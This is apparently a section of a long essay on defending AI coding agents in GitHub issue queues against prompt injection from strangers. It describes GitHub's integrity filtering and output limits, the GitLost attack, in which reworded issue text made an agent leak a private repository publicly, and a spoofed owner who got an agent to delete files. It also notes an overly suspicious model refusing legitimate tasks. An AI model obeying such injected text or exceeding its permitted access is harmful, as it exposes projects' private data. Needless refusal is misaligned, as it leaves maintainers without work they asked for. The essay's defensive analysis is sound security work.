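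Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports a test of this kind on real companies. Researchers examined 8,265 files that websites publish to guide language models and found 120 that pointed to packages or web domains nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen more followed. According to the records, coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved in the installations. An origin check would have confirmed that the files came from the websites, but the websites didn't control the packages the files named. Before installing each package, an agent could have looked up who owned it and how long it had existed.

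Running the program afterwards is a poor substitute for that lookup. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies instruction files that steer an agent towards a malicious package. It separately counts the attacks in which the finished code still runs and also triggers the malicious behaviour. A replacement date library could likewise read every date correctly while also doing something malicious.

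Content checks can't rule out future harm from a library that is harmless on the day of the request, because its owner could wait until the project depends on it and then release a malicious version. Inspecting the current code wouldn't reveal that plan. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* that even existing harmful intent can disappear among the technical details of a request. Someone in the project, rather than a stranger, has to decide whether to rely on the library's owner for years.

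The stranger may be right that the old library is unmaintained. Without installing anything, an agent can confirm the library's last release date, list possible replacements and leave the choice to a maintainer. If the maintainer then assigns the stranger's issue to Copilot, GitHub treats the task as coming from her. She may have checked only that the old library was out of date, so the agent should still examine the new one before adding it.

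## GitHub Agentic Workflows: filtering what an agent reads by who wrote it

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a tool for running AI agents in GitHub Actions. A maintainer describes a job, such as labelling new issues or updating the documentation, in plain English in a Markdown file, and the tool converts the file into an ordinary workflow. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview in June. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that it left preview on 28 October and is now available to every repository on github.com.

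When an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows looks up an issue, comment or pull request, a program called the gateway first checks who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it. The gateway removes items that don't qualify before the model sees them, so an agent may never see a stranger's request that a public project adopt a new date library. GitHub calls this integrity filtering, and it is probably the most explicit rule in use for basing access on a task's origin.

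### Integrity levels

GitHub ranks content in five levels.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a branch inside a public repository; text by trusted bots and listed users; everything in a private repository |
| `unapproved` | Text by accounts labelled CONTRIBUTOR or FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR |
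| `none` | Everything else, including text by accounts labelled FIRST_TIMER or NONE |
| `blocked` | Text by accounts the project has blocked |

A project chooses a minimum level, and the agent can read everything at that level or higher. With a minimum of `approved`, the agent can read merged code and members' issues, but not an issue by someone who once contributed a patch. With a minimum of `none`, it can read content from everyone except blocked accounts.

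GitHub applies `approved` to public repositories that set no minimum. Private and internal repositories have no filter by default, and setting `approved` in a private one changes little, because everything there already counts as approved. So if a support system files customers' emails as issues in a private repository, those emails get the same level as the lead developer's instructions.

The filter relies on author association, so it has the same flaws. If GitHub mislabels a maintainer as CONTRIBUTOR, the project can add her to a list of trusted users.

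GitHub Next, the company's research group, argues that attackers can keep evading searches for malicious instructions by rewording them or splitting them across several fields. The gateway instead filters text by GitHub's own record of who wrote it, so an attacker gains nothing by forging a note from a maintainer.

The agent, however, gets no sign that the gateway has removed anything. If it requests the latest twenty issues and the gateway drops fifteen, it receives only five, and could report that nobody has complained about a crash when fifteen people have. Maintainers can find the removed items in a log, which gives each item's author and the reason for its removal.

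The filter is also less complete for scripts that run before the agent starts. GitHub applies the minimum level to what these scripts fetch, but not the project's lists of blocked users, trusted users and labels. A script that saves recent issues to a file for the agent could therefore include a member's issue that a colleague has marked as off limits to agents.

### Starting a run and reading the text

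GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a separate check on the role and permissions of whoever triggers a run. Suppose a maintainer starts the agent by commenting on a newcomer's crash report. She passes this check, but her comment doesn't raise the level of the newcomer's text. If the minimum level is `approved`, the gateway removes the report when the agent tries to fetch it. With Copilot, assigning the issue would alone have passed its description to the agent.

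The newcomer's text may still reach the agent without passing the gateway's check. Before the agent starts, GitHub cleans up the title, description or comment that triggered the run and can pass it to the agent directly. The cleanup disables mentions, converts HTML tags and removes links to unlisted sites. GitHub doesn't list an integrity check as part of it, and the gateway checks only what the agent or a setup script fetches. If outsiders' issues can start a project's agent, the project should test whether their text reaches the prompt this way.

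### A newcomer's issue with two labels

A project can change the level of particular items. The gateway works out an item's ordinary level, then applies the first of these rules that matches:

1. If the project has blocked the author, the item is `blocked`.
2. If the item has a refusal label, it is `none`.
3. If the author is on the list of trusted users, it is at least `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, it is at least `approved`.
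5. Otherwise, it keeps its ordinary level.

Suppose a newcomer whom GitHub labels NONE reports a crash in a public project whose minimum is `approved`. The project uses `human-reviewed` as its approval label and `needs-security-review` as its refusal label.

| State of the issue | Level | Can the agent fetch it? |
|---|---|---|
| No label | `none` | No |
| `human-reviewed` | `approved` | Yes |
| Both labels | `none` | No |
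| Both labels, and the project has blocked the author | `blocked` | No |

The order in which the labels were added doesn't matter. If someone removes the refusal label, the issue becomes readable again because the old approval still counts. An agent with a minimum of `none` can read the issue even while it has the refusal label, so a project that wants to hide an author's text from every agent has to block the author.

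Maintainers can also use emoji reactions if the project turns that option on. A thumbs-up or heart raises an item to `approved`, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to `none`. If an item has both kinds, the disapproval takes precedence. Reactions are useful for comments, which can't have labels. If another newcomer posts steps to reproduce the crash under an approved issue, a maintainer can approve just that comment. GitHub doesn't explain what happens when an issue has both a refusal label and a thumbs-up.

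A reaction counts only if the person who added it has a high enough level. The approval label has no such condition, so anyone or anything that can apply labels can raise an issue's level. A project should make sure its triage agent can't apply the approval label, because a stranger could otherwise try to get the agent to approve the stranger's own issue.

### Edits after approval

An approval appears to remain valid after the author edits the issue. Under the rules GitHub documented in May 2026, the gateway checks whether the issue currently has the label, but not whether the issue was edited after the label was added. The newcomer could wait for the `human-reviewed` label, replace the crash report with something else, and have the new text count as approved. The same seems to apply to approval by thumbs-up.

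The highest level, `merged`, may have this problem too. A commit can't change after a merge, but a pull request's description can, and GitHub gives merged pull requests this level without treating the description separately. An outsider who once had a spelling correction merged could apparently edit that pull request's description and have the new text treated as `merged`. A project can check both cases by making a harmless edit from an outside account.

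Until GitHub ties an approval to a specific version of an issue's text, a project can use an ordinary workflow to remove the approval label whenever somebody edits the issue. An agent could still read the new text in the short time before the label is removed, but this is much better than an approval that never expires.

### Information flow control

GitHub Next built the filter on decentralized information flow control, an established method for tracking how data moves through a system. Each item and each agent carries secrecy tags, which record the private sources the data came from, and integrity tags, which record how far somebody has vouched for it.

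An agent may read an item if it meets two conditions:

- The agent has all of the item's secrecy tags.
- The item has all of the integrity tags that the agent requires.

For writing, both conditions are reversed:

- The destination has all of the agent's secrecy tags.
- The agent has all of the destination's integrity tags.

S(X) is the set of secrecy tags on X, and I(X) is its set of integrity tags. An agent A may read an item R when S(R) ⊆ S(A) and I(A) ⊆ I(R). It may write to R when S(A) ⊆ S(R) and I(R) ⊆ I(A).

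Suppose a company has a public repository called `website` and a private one called `payments`. Its agent has the secrecy tag `payments` and requires the integrity tag `approved`. The agent can read a colleague's issue in `payments`, because the agent has the secrecy tag and the issue has the integrity tag. It can't read a stranger's issue in `website`, because the issue, though public, has no `approved` tag. It also can't comment in `website`, because a public comment has no `payments` tag and the agent might reveal private information in it.

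One component, called a guard, contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns the tags. Another only compares the sets. To support Jira, GitHub would write a new guard and leave the comparison unchanged. Neither decision depends on a language model's judgement, so an attacker can't get an exception by writing persuasive text.

GitHub enforces only part of this theory. GitHub Next explains that the tool tracks secrecy tags but doesn't yet use them to block anything, so the agent in the example could still comment on `website`.

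The integrity rule for writing data is meant to stop an agent that has read untrusted text from passing it on as trusted. GitHub applies this rule to the notes that agents keep between runs. According to its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), runs at different integrity levels store their notes separately, so a coding agent doesn't inherit notes from an agent that reads strangers' issues.

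Comments seem to have weaker protection. GitHub's guide to automated maintenance lists `github-actions` among the bots whose text counts as `approved`. If a triage agent uses that account to post a summary of a stranger's report, the summary could therefore reach a coding agent even though the gateway would remove the report itself. The same can happen when Copilot opens a pull request based on a stranger's issue, since Copilot is a trusted bot and its branch is in the repository.

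### Limits on what the agent can write

The filter can't do much for an agent whose job is to read strangers' reports. Such an agent will sometimes do what a stranger tells it to, and GitHub's other defence is designed for that case. GitHub's *Under the hood* says the designers assume an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so they give it no secrets and no permission to change anything on GitHub.

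To post a comment, an agent writes a request to a file. After the agent finishes, a separate job checks that the project allows the action and that the agent hasn't exceeded its quota, such as three pull requests per run. The job then removes suspicious content and posts the comment with its own credentials. GitHub calls the permitted actions safe outputs.

By default, the agent can't choose which issue to change. The job changes the issue that started the run, unless the project has let the agent pick another. This default would have stopped the fake runbook in Azure's issues, which told the triage agent to change the labels on a different pull request.

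Another AI agent checks whether the requests contain leaked secrets or malicious code, and it can stop the run before anything reaches GitHub. It has no write access, but it is still a language model, and Copilot's review of harmful bug fixes showed how much a language model can miss when a change looks plausible.

These limits let a project set a lower minimum level for a triage agent that can only label and comment than for an agent that opens pull requests. The latter should read only text that somebody in the project has accepted. GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent acting within its limits may still produce something that looks legitimate but is inappropriate.

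The protections don't cover workflows with direct write permissions or jobs that a project adds itself, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026 Noma Security published an attack that stayed within those limits. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. Its agent could read the issue, comment on it, and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

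In a public repository, Levi opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automated process assigned the issue, and the assignment started the agent, which read the introductory file of a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The agent's safeguards should have prevented this, but Levi got past them by varying the wording of the request.

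The workflow treated the assignment as a decision to start work, although no person had made that decision. The limits on output didn't help because the agent posted a permitted comment on the permitted issue. Levi calls the attacker unauthenticated, which is slightly too strong because opening an issue requires a GitHub account.

It is less clear why the integrity filter didn't remove the issue. Under GitHub's default for public repositories, an agent shouldn't be able to fetch a stranger's text. Levi's list of the workflow's settings doesn't include a minimum integrity level. The project may have lowered that level, the test account may have belonged to the organisation, or the text may have reached the prompt without passing through the gateway. Each would need a different fix, so GitLost is better evidence of the missing control on secrecy than of a fault in the filter.

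The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the flaw has no fix in code and that GitHub had not documented it. GitHub Next does acknowledge the general weakness that integrity filtering can't prevent leaks between repositories, and says it plans to control secrecy too. That control would be a fix in code. No such rule can guarantee that the model will ignore an attacker's instructions, but once the agent had read the private file, the writing rule would have blocked a public comment, however well the attacker had worded the issue.

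News reports disagreed about who was at fault. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents GitLost as a flaw in the product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration. Both have a point. Somebody had to give the agent access to private repositories, but GitHub's `allowed-repos` setting, which controls which repositories an agent may read, defaults to every repository the agent's token can reach.

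A project can already prevent this leak by restricting an agent that comments in public to the repository where it comments, or to public repositories only. GitHub's maintenance guide suggests `myorg/*` for `allowed-repos`, but that value would not have stopped GitLost because it includes the organisation's private repositories.

GitHub Next also concedes that the filter fails if someone takes over a maintainer's account, since the intruder's comments would count as `approved`. It also fails against a hostile maintainer like Jia Tan. In both cases, the limits on output would still apply unless the person could also change the workflow.

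### Useful reports from strangers

The default minimum for public projects removes text by almost everyone who reports bugs. An agent looking for duplicates would compare a new report only with issues by insiders. An agent fixing a bug wouldn't see a user's comment explaining how to reproduce it. A maintainer can approve these items one at a time, but then she has to read the queue herself, and the main reason to have a triage agent is to save her that work.

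GitHub recommends putting a triage workflow, Repo Assist, in front of the agents that change code. It labels and comments on incoming issues. GitHub describes it as seeing everything, including text from untrusted users, so that no report goes unnoticed. But GitHub's guide sets its minimum to `unapproved`, which excludes accounts labelled NONE. A user who has never contributed code will probably have that label when reporting a first bug. Under the documented rules, Repo Assist could not fetch many of the reports it is supposed to catch. A project that wants it to read them all should set the minimum to `none`.

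The stricter setting would have excluded nearly all the outsiders' attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census, but such attacks were very rare. For a triage agent that can only label and comment, avoiding so few attacks doesn't seem worth excluding so many honest reports. The setting suits a coding agent much better, since a coding agent needs to read only the issues that somebody has decided to fix.

A project that lets strangers' issues start its agent should also limit how often the agent runs. GitHub's tool has a setting for this, which keeps a flood of new issues from using up the project's budget.

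### GitHub's other controls on workflows

In June 2026, GitHub also introduced a preview of controls on who can start any workflow, with or without an agent (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes rules that administrators can set for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise. One kind of rule lists the people, roles and apps that may trigger workflows, and another lists the permitted events. By default, everyone with write access can still trigger workflows, but an administrator can now let someone contribute code without letting them start workflows.

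These rules override individual workflow files, so a rule against outsiders triggering workflows would probably have applied to Cline's triage agent, even though Cline's workflow file let anyone trigger it. Administrators can test a rule before enforcing it to see which runs it would block.

In July GitHub began pausing potentially malicious workflow runs in public repositories. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) explains that someone with write access has to approve such a run while logged in to GitHub's website. A thief with only an access token, like those who posed as Dependabot in 2023, shouldn't be able to approve the run. GitHub hasn't disclosed how it recognises suspicious runs, so projects can't tell how many it misses.

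GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that, from 2 December, public repositories have to explicitly allow the event that gives workflows access to a project's secrets when they handle outsiders' pull requests. Repositories can allow it for particular workflow files. A project that uses the event to run Gemini on pull requests from forks would now need to allow it. The change doesn't affect private repositories or agents that start from issues.

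GitHub's approvals for issue automation apply after the agent has read an issue and proposed a change. GitHub (2026) released them as a preview in July. They cover labels, types, other fields, assignments and closing an issue. According to GitHub, they work with both Copilot automations and Agentic Workflows, but don't apply to changes people make by hand. GitHub shows each held change in a panel on the issue, with the agent's reasons and its stated confidence. A maintainer can accept or decline changes one at a time or all at once.

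When a stranger wrote the issue, the agent's reasons and confidence are weak evidence because the stranger's text may have influenced both. Approval is most useful for labels that would raise the issue's integrity level and assignments that would hand it to a coding agent. Before accepting either, the maintainer should read the issue itself, including its edit history.

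## How an agent should weigh who is asking

The table compares the main cases, including three that involved no AI agent.

| Case | Who wrote the request | Who started the run | Signal relied on | What the signal proved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot and the two translations | An outsider | A maintainer, by assigning the issue | Her write access | She wanted the visible task done | Copilot also followed text she couldn't see |
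| Copilot's timing flaw | An outsider | A maintainer, by assigning the issue | Her write access | She wanted the text she had read | The author replaced the text before Copilot read it |
| Cline's triage agent | An outsider | The same outsider, by filing the issue | None | Nothing | The agent would run commands for anyone |
| Google's triage agent (PromptPwnd) | Testers acting as an outsider | The testers, by filing the issue | A mention of GEMINI.md in the issue | Nothing | The agent took a claim for a project file |
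| Instruction files (GitInject) | A contributor | The contributor's pull request | The file's name | Nothing until someone merges the file | The contributor gave the reviewer its instructions |
| XZ Utils | Jia Tan | No agent | Tan's account and write access | Tan really was a maintainer | The maintainer was hostile |
| CodeBreach | Wiz, acting as an outsider | Wiz, by opening a pull request | Part of an account number | Nothing | A stranger's number contained a trusted one |
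| Dependabot commits | Someone with stolen tokens | No agent | The name on the commit | Nothing | Malicious commits looked like routine updates |
| Jira support ticket | A customer | An employee | The employee's permissions | The employee could see the data | The customer gained the employee's access |
| GitLost | An outsider | A program that assigned the issue | The assignment | Only that the assignment had happened | The agent posted a private file in public |
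| Kings_Herald | A Discord player | The owner's automated setup | The account that filed the issue | A bot had passed on a message | GitHub had no record of the player |
| Bait issues | The repository's owner | A visitor looking for work | The owner's standing | The owner controls the repository | The owner asked for favours from the visitor's account |

In most of these cases, the platform had a correct record that would have helped, but the workflow relied on something else. GitHub's records showed that the author of the Cline issue had no role in the project, and they included Wiz's full account number.

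The cases need different remedies. An exact lookup would have been enough where the software trusted something an attacker could type or obtain, as with the mention of GEMINI.md. With Copilot and the support desk, the lookup correctly identified the person who started the run, but someone else had written the text. A better identity check would not have helped against Jia Tan or the owner of the bait issues, because both had the standing their accounts showed. In those cases, an agent has to check what that standing entitles them to request.

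### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct an application within those limits, and users direct the work within what both allow, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

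In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old and found that the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of instructions by source, was fundamentally unchanged. The more detailed wording in the earlier *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) is therefore probably still a fair guide.

In that edition, tool output, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default. If an agent fetches an issue with a tool, it should treat any instructions in the issue as information. A user can delegate authority to such text, even without saying so. For example, a user who asks for a new feature normally expects the agent to follow the project's AGENTS.md file and relevant code comments.

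The agent has to judge how far the delegation goes. OpenAI wants it to ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about those that might be intended but could have serious side effects. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow a page on the company's wiki, where an intruder has added a step that turns off two-factor authentication. The assistant should still stop and check with the user.

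These rules also depend on where the text appears. Plain text in a developer's or user's message has the authority of that message, so a workflow that pastes a stranger's issue title into its prompt, as Cline's did, gives the stranger's words the operator's authority. Cline's agent ran on Claude, which OpenAI's rules don't cover, but the mistake would be the same. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put untrusted text in a marked block or a format such as JSON. When they haven't, it wants the model to work out the boundaries as best it can.

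The October 2026 revision lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. It also makes control of side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference. In an issue queue, the change may let a maintainer tell the agent not to ask before doing something drastic.

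Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes one of the new examples, an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks before paying if the bank details have changed. The user's standing permission covers routine payments, but a fraudster would want to slip in a new account number. A coding agent working from an issue queue could treat a changed download address in a dependency update the same way. Cornelißen also quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

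*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) lists three kinds of principal, the parties whose instructions Claude should act on: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, such as those in a shared document or a search result, as information to take into account. The constitution mostly gives Claude factors to weigh, with few fixed rules, because Anthropic wants Claude to handle situations that rules would miss.

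In an issue queue, the project is the operator, a maintainer who mentions @claude is the user, and a stranger who files an issue is neither. But the model may receive the stranger's issue and the lead maintainer's comment in the same tool result, and by default both companies' rules then put them in the same category. OpenAI does tell the model to consider how much control the user has over the source of a tool's instructions, but the model can't do that for an issue thread unless somebody tells it who wrote each comment and what authority they have.

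### Whether models follow the ranking

OpenAI trains its models to resist instructions from the wrong source, and they score well on its own tests. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that the latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the company had trained another model to find new attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% against direct attacks on the instruction ranking and 97.13% against indirect injection.

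The second figure matters more here, because strangers' issues reach an agent indirectly. If it means the model resists 97.13% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries. Anyone can file that many issues. Real attempts would be less independent, and many would be weaker than OpenAI's, but the calculation shows why a small failure rate doesn't justify giving the agent a publishing token.

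Those tests mostly involve a few broad categories of source. An issue thread may contain text from an owner, a maintainer, a triage volunteer, a past contributor and a newcomer, each with different authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether models can follow a finer ranking in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026). They tagged conflicting instructions with privilege levels, up to twelve in one task, and told the model to follow the instruction with the higher level. In the coding half of the test, one instruction might be to indent with tabs and another to indent with four spaces. None of the instructions were disguised or malicious.

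The best models completed only about 40% of the 853 tasks. A model failed the whole task if it broke a single winning instruction, so this score understates how often models followed each instruction. The coding tasks had six winning style rules on average, and a model that followed each one 86% of the time would satisfy all six in about 40% of tasks. Most issue queues also need far fewer than twelve privilege levels. But performance fell as the number of levels rose, and the results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by more than 8% when only the format of the privilege tags changed. Newer models may do better, but maintainers shouldn't assume that a model will follow their labels just because the labels are accurate.

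In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity. Chat software marks each passage as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. They put identical text under different marks and trained a simple classifier to detect from this activity which source the model attributed the text to. They then tested the classifier on text whose style didn't match its mark. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when marked correctly, 83% with no marks, and 85% when marked as the user's words.

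This confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. When the researchers rewrote forged reasoning in a different style but kept its argument, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A plain statement about who wrote a passage could also mislead the models. Ordinary injections mostly failed against the same models, which included GPT-5 and are no longer current, so the study doesn't show that every forged note works. But it suggests that a note written like a maintainer's gains some authority from its style alone.

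*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also describes the ranking as brittle in recent evaluations, where commercial models can give too much weight to a lower-ranked request.

None of these studies gives an agent both a verified record of an issue's author and a false claim in the issue. A case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) comes closer. A tester changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner and opened a new private channel. The agent accepted the tester as its owner and deleted files on request. The study suggests putting the owner's permanent user ID, which other Discord users can't copy, in the agent's instructions. The agent would then have a reliable ID to check against, but it could still fail to check, whereas an ordinary script would do so every time.

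### A procedure for weighing a request

An agent, or the software around it, can work through five steps:

1. Get the identities of the author, any editors and the person who started the run from the platform, never from the message.
2. Ask whether the person behind the request may authorise this particular effect.
3. Check that the text this person endorsed is the text the agent is reading.
4. If nobody with authority has asked for the effect, treat the request as a report to investigate.
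5. If the effect is large or hard to undo, ask a maintainer before going ahead.

The agent should first compare permanent account numbers and look up current permission levels. If a lookup fails, it should treat the person's authority as unknown and act as if there were none. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, points out that even a valid cryptographic signature shows only that someone used the key, not that its owner approved the purchase.

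The second step is the one most workflows leave out. They check whether someone is trusted and then let that person ask for anything. The answer should depend on the effect, and these defaults would suit many projects:

| Effect | Whose request is enough |
|---|---|
| Reading an issue, reproducing a bug without access to secrets | Anyone's, within a budget |
| Sorting an issue with a label that grants nothing | Anyone's report, but the agent chooses the label |
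| Changing code on a separate branch | Someone with write access |
| Adding a dependency, editing a workflow, weakening a test or security check | Someone with write access, with a second person's review |
| Publishing a release, revealing a secret, giving someone access | Nobody's through the queue; a maintainer does it herself |
| Using the accounts or private files of the agent's user | Only that user's |

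For the third step, the agent needs to know when the endorsement happened and whether anyone edited the text afterwards. It should also compare what the endorser could see with what it has received. *Beyond the Mandate* describes the same problem in payments, where the summary on a buyer's screen may differ from the order the buyer signs. Similarly, a maintainer may assign an issue without seeing the text hidden in it.

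The fourth step lets the agent use a stranger's text without obeying it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that the same message can be an instruction or data, depending on the context. Suppose a stranger writes, "The importer crashes on empty files, so remove the validation." The agent can test whether the importer crashes on empty files. Removing the validation is the stranger's idea for a fix, which the agent can mention to a maintainer or replace with a better one.

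The last step works only if the agent asks rarely and gives the maintainer enough information to decide. OpenAI warns that frequent confirmations of trivial actions could teach people to approve everything automatically. When the agent does ask, it should say what the change does and who requested it, as in "This replaces the library that checks login tokens, and an account with no role in the project requested it. Should I open a pull request?", rather than just "May I continue?" If the maintainer doesn't answer, the agent should leave the change undone and the issue open.

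### Six requests

Suppose a newcomer reports that a website's password-reset links never expire, and attaches a patch. The permission lookup returns "read", so the newcomer can't authorise a change to the login code. But the agent can create a reset link on a test copy of the site, move the clock forward and see whether the link still works. If it does, the agent should promptly and privately tell the maintainers that the flaw is real and give its opinion of the patch. It should test the patch only on a machine without secrets, because doing so means running a stranger's code. An agent that dismissed reports because of who sent them would repeat the mistake Cline made when it left an outsider's correct report unanswered for weeks.

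On another GitHub issue, someone comments that Priya, a maintainer, approved the change on a call that morning. The call may well have happened, but the agent has only the commenter's word for it, so it should ask Priya to confirm from her own account, which takes her a few seconds. If the commenter is also a maintainer and the change needs only one person's approval, the agent can act on his request without Priya's. If the change needs two people's approval, his report of what she said can't count as the second.

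If an issue's author edits it after a maintainer assigns it to the agent, the agent should work from the version that was current at assignment and mention the edit in its pull request. If the author has deleted that version from the history, the agent can't tell what the maintainer endorsed and should ask her to look again. The agent can follow the maintainer's own edits, because she is entitled to change her request. The author could also have edited the issue just before the assignment, after the maintainer had finished reading it. The platform doesn't record when she read it, so an edit shortly before the assignment is a reason to point out what changed, at least if the new text asks for more than the old.

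A company's support bot files an issue saying that a customer wants the export limit raised to ten million rows. The project lists the bot's account as trusted. The agent can reasonably trust the bot about something it measured itself, such as a failed nightly build, but here the bot is only passing on a customer's words. The agent should look for the customer's identity in a field that the customer can't fill in, and treat the request as a customer's suggestion. If the bot doesn't record who asked, the agent should assume it could have been anyone.

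In the fifth request, a real maintainer asks the agent to turn off a signature check in the build because it keeps failing. She has write access, her account number matches and nobody has edited the issue. The agent has no reason to accuse her, and flaky checks do waste people's time. It can find out why the check fails, prepare the change on a branch, clearly name the disabled check in the title, and request a second maintainer's review. It might also suggest a narrower change, such as skipping the check for one package for a week. Jia Tan's change to the bug-finding builds in XZ also came with a plausible technical reason, and a second reviewer might have accepted it, but review at least ensures that someone else has looked at the change.

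Finally, suppose a developer's coding agent finds an issue in another person's project. The owner asks anyone working on it to star the owner's other repositories, run a setup script that collects system details, and then fix a bug. The agent's user asked it to fix bugs, so it can copy the project and write the fix. Starring repositories isn't part of that job, and the owner has no authority over the user's account. The script might be a legitimate diagnostic tool, but it would send information from the user's computer, so the agent should run it only if the user agrees after hearing what it collects. If the owner won't accept the fix without the stars, the agent can tell the user and let them decide.

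### Objections

Open-source projects depend on strangers, and a procedure like this could shut newcomers out, especially where maintainers seldom look at the queue. If the agent has to ask a maintainer, a newcomer's request may sit unanswered. But the procedure only stops newcomers from directing the agent. They can still report a bug, and the agent can reproduce it and save the maintainer an hour of work. Most projects never let newcomers get code changed without a maintainer's agreement, and an agent that allowed this would be allowing it for everyone who creates an account.

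The delay is still a drawback. A project can reduce it by letting the agent investigate outsiders' reports up to a daily spending limit. The project should also tell newcomers what happened to their reports. A comment such as "I reproduced this and a maintainer needs to decide on the fix" is much better than the silence a newcomer gets when a filter removes the issue before the agent sees it.

Another objection is that the agent will judge people's status instead of their code. This can happen, as shown by the tests in which models overlooked more flaws in code from supposedly senior authors. But whether a change is correct is a separate question from whether anyone with authority wants it. If the reviewing model never sees the author's name, a maintainer's code gets the same review as a stranger's. Status will still have some influence, because a maintainer can start work that a stranger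 can't, so more of her mistakes will reach review.

An agent that ignored the requester's status altogether would rely too heavily on the review. Many of the harmful bug reports described earlier got past both the filters and Copilot's review.

The hardest objection to answer is that many widely used projects have only one maintainer, who has nobody to provide a second review. A sole maintainer can still confirm drastic requests outside GitHub and impose a waiting period on herself. If the agent holds every change to the release process for a day and notifies her at once, she has time to notice a request she never made or reconsider one she made late at night.

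Neither measure helps if a sole maintainer is the attacker or approves her own mistakes. People who use the project would then have to protect themselves, for example by building releases from the public code, as Arch Linux began to do with XZ. A sole maintainer may also reasonably decide that a day's delay is too much for a hobby. She should then keep the agent away from releases and secrets altogether, which adds no work or delay to each change.

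### Enforcement outside the model

Ordinary software can do the first and third steps without a model. It can look up an account, compare two timestamps and discard text edited too late. It can also do part of the second step, since a list of protected files and a permission level are often enough to decide a case. A model would do these things less reliably and could be persuaded to skip them.

Scripts can be wrong too. NVIDIA's guard accepted the "read" permission that every visitor has, AWS's filters matched part of an account number, and Cline's setting allowed everyone. A faulty script makes the same error every time, which does harm until it is fixed but also makes the fault easy to reproduce, fix and test for. A model's failures are harder to diagnose when its answers change with the format of a label.

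The credentials a project gives its agent matter more than either kind of check, because they limit the damage when both fail. OpenAI proposes recording an agent's permitted tools, time limit and maximum cost in a structured form so that the platform can enforce them. A project could write such a record for each kind of run and allow fewer tools in runs that read strangers' text.

A script, however, can't tell that a request for two translations doesn't need an unfamiliar package, or that a fix shouldn't require starring a repository. It will also pass a request to hide something from the reviewer if the right account made it. Only a model or a person can notice such things. The fourth and fifth steps also need that kind of judgement, to separate the useful part of a report from the rest and to decide when an effect is serious enough to ask about.

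A script's check of authority can be combined with the model's judgement by letting the model restrict what the agent does, but never extend it. The model may still refuse or question a request that the script finds has the right authority, but it can't approve one that the script finds lacks it, however good the explanation in the issue. The October 2026 Model Spec has a related rule, which Mowshowitz notes is new, that a model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action or taking an indirect route. Without such a rule, a triage agent in an issue queue could ask a coding agent with more access to make a change that the triage agent isn't allowed to make.

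With this arrangement, a model that is deceived by a forged note can do only what the script would have allowed anyway. But an overly suspicious model will leave legitimate tasks undone, as Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes did. The agent should report each refusal and its reason so that maintainers can correct the mistaken ones.
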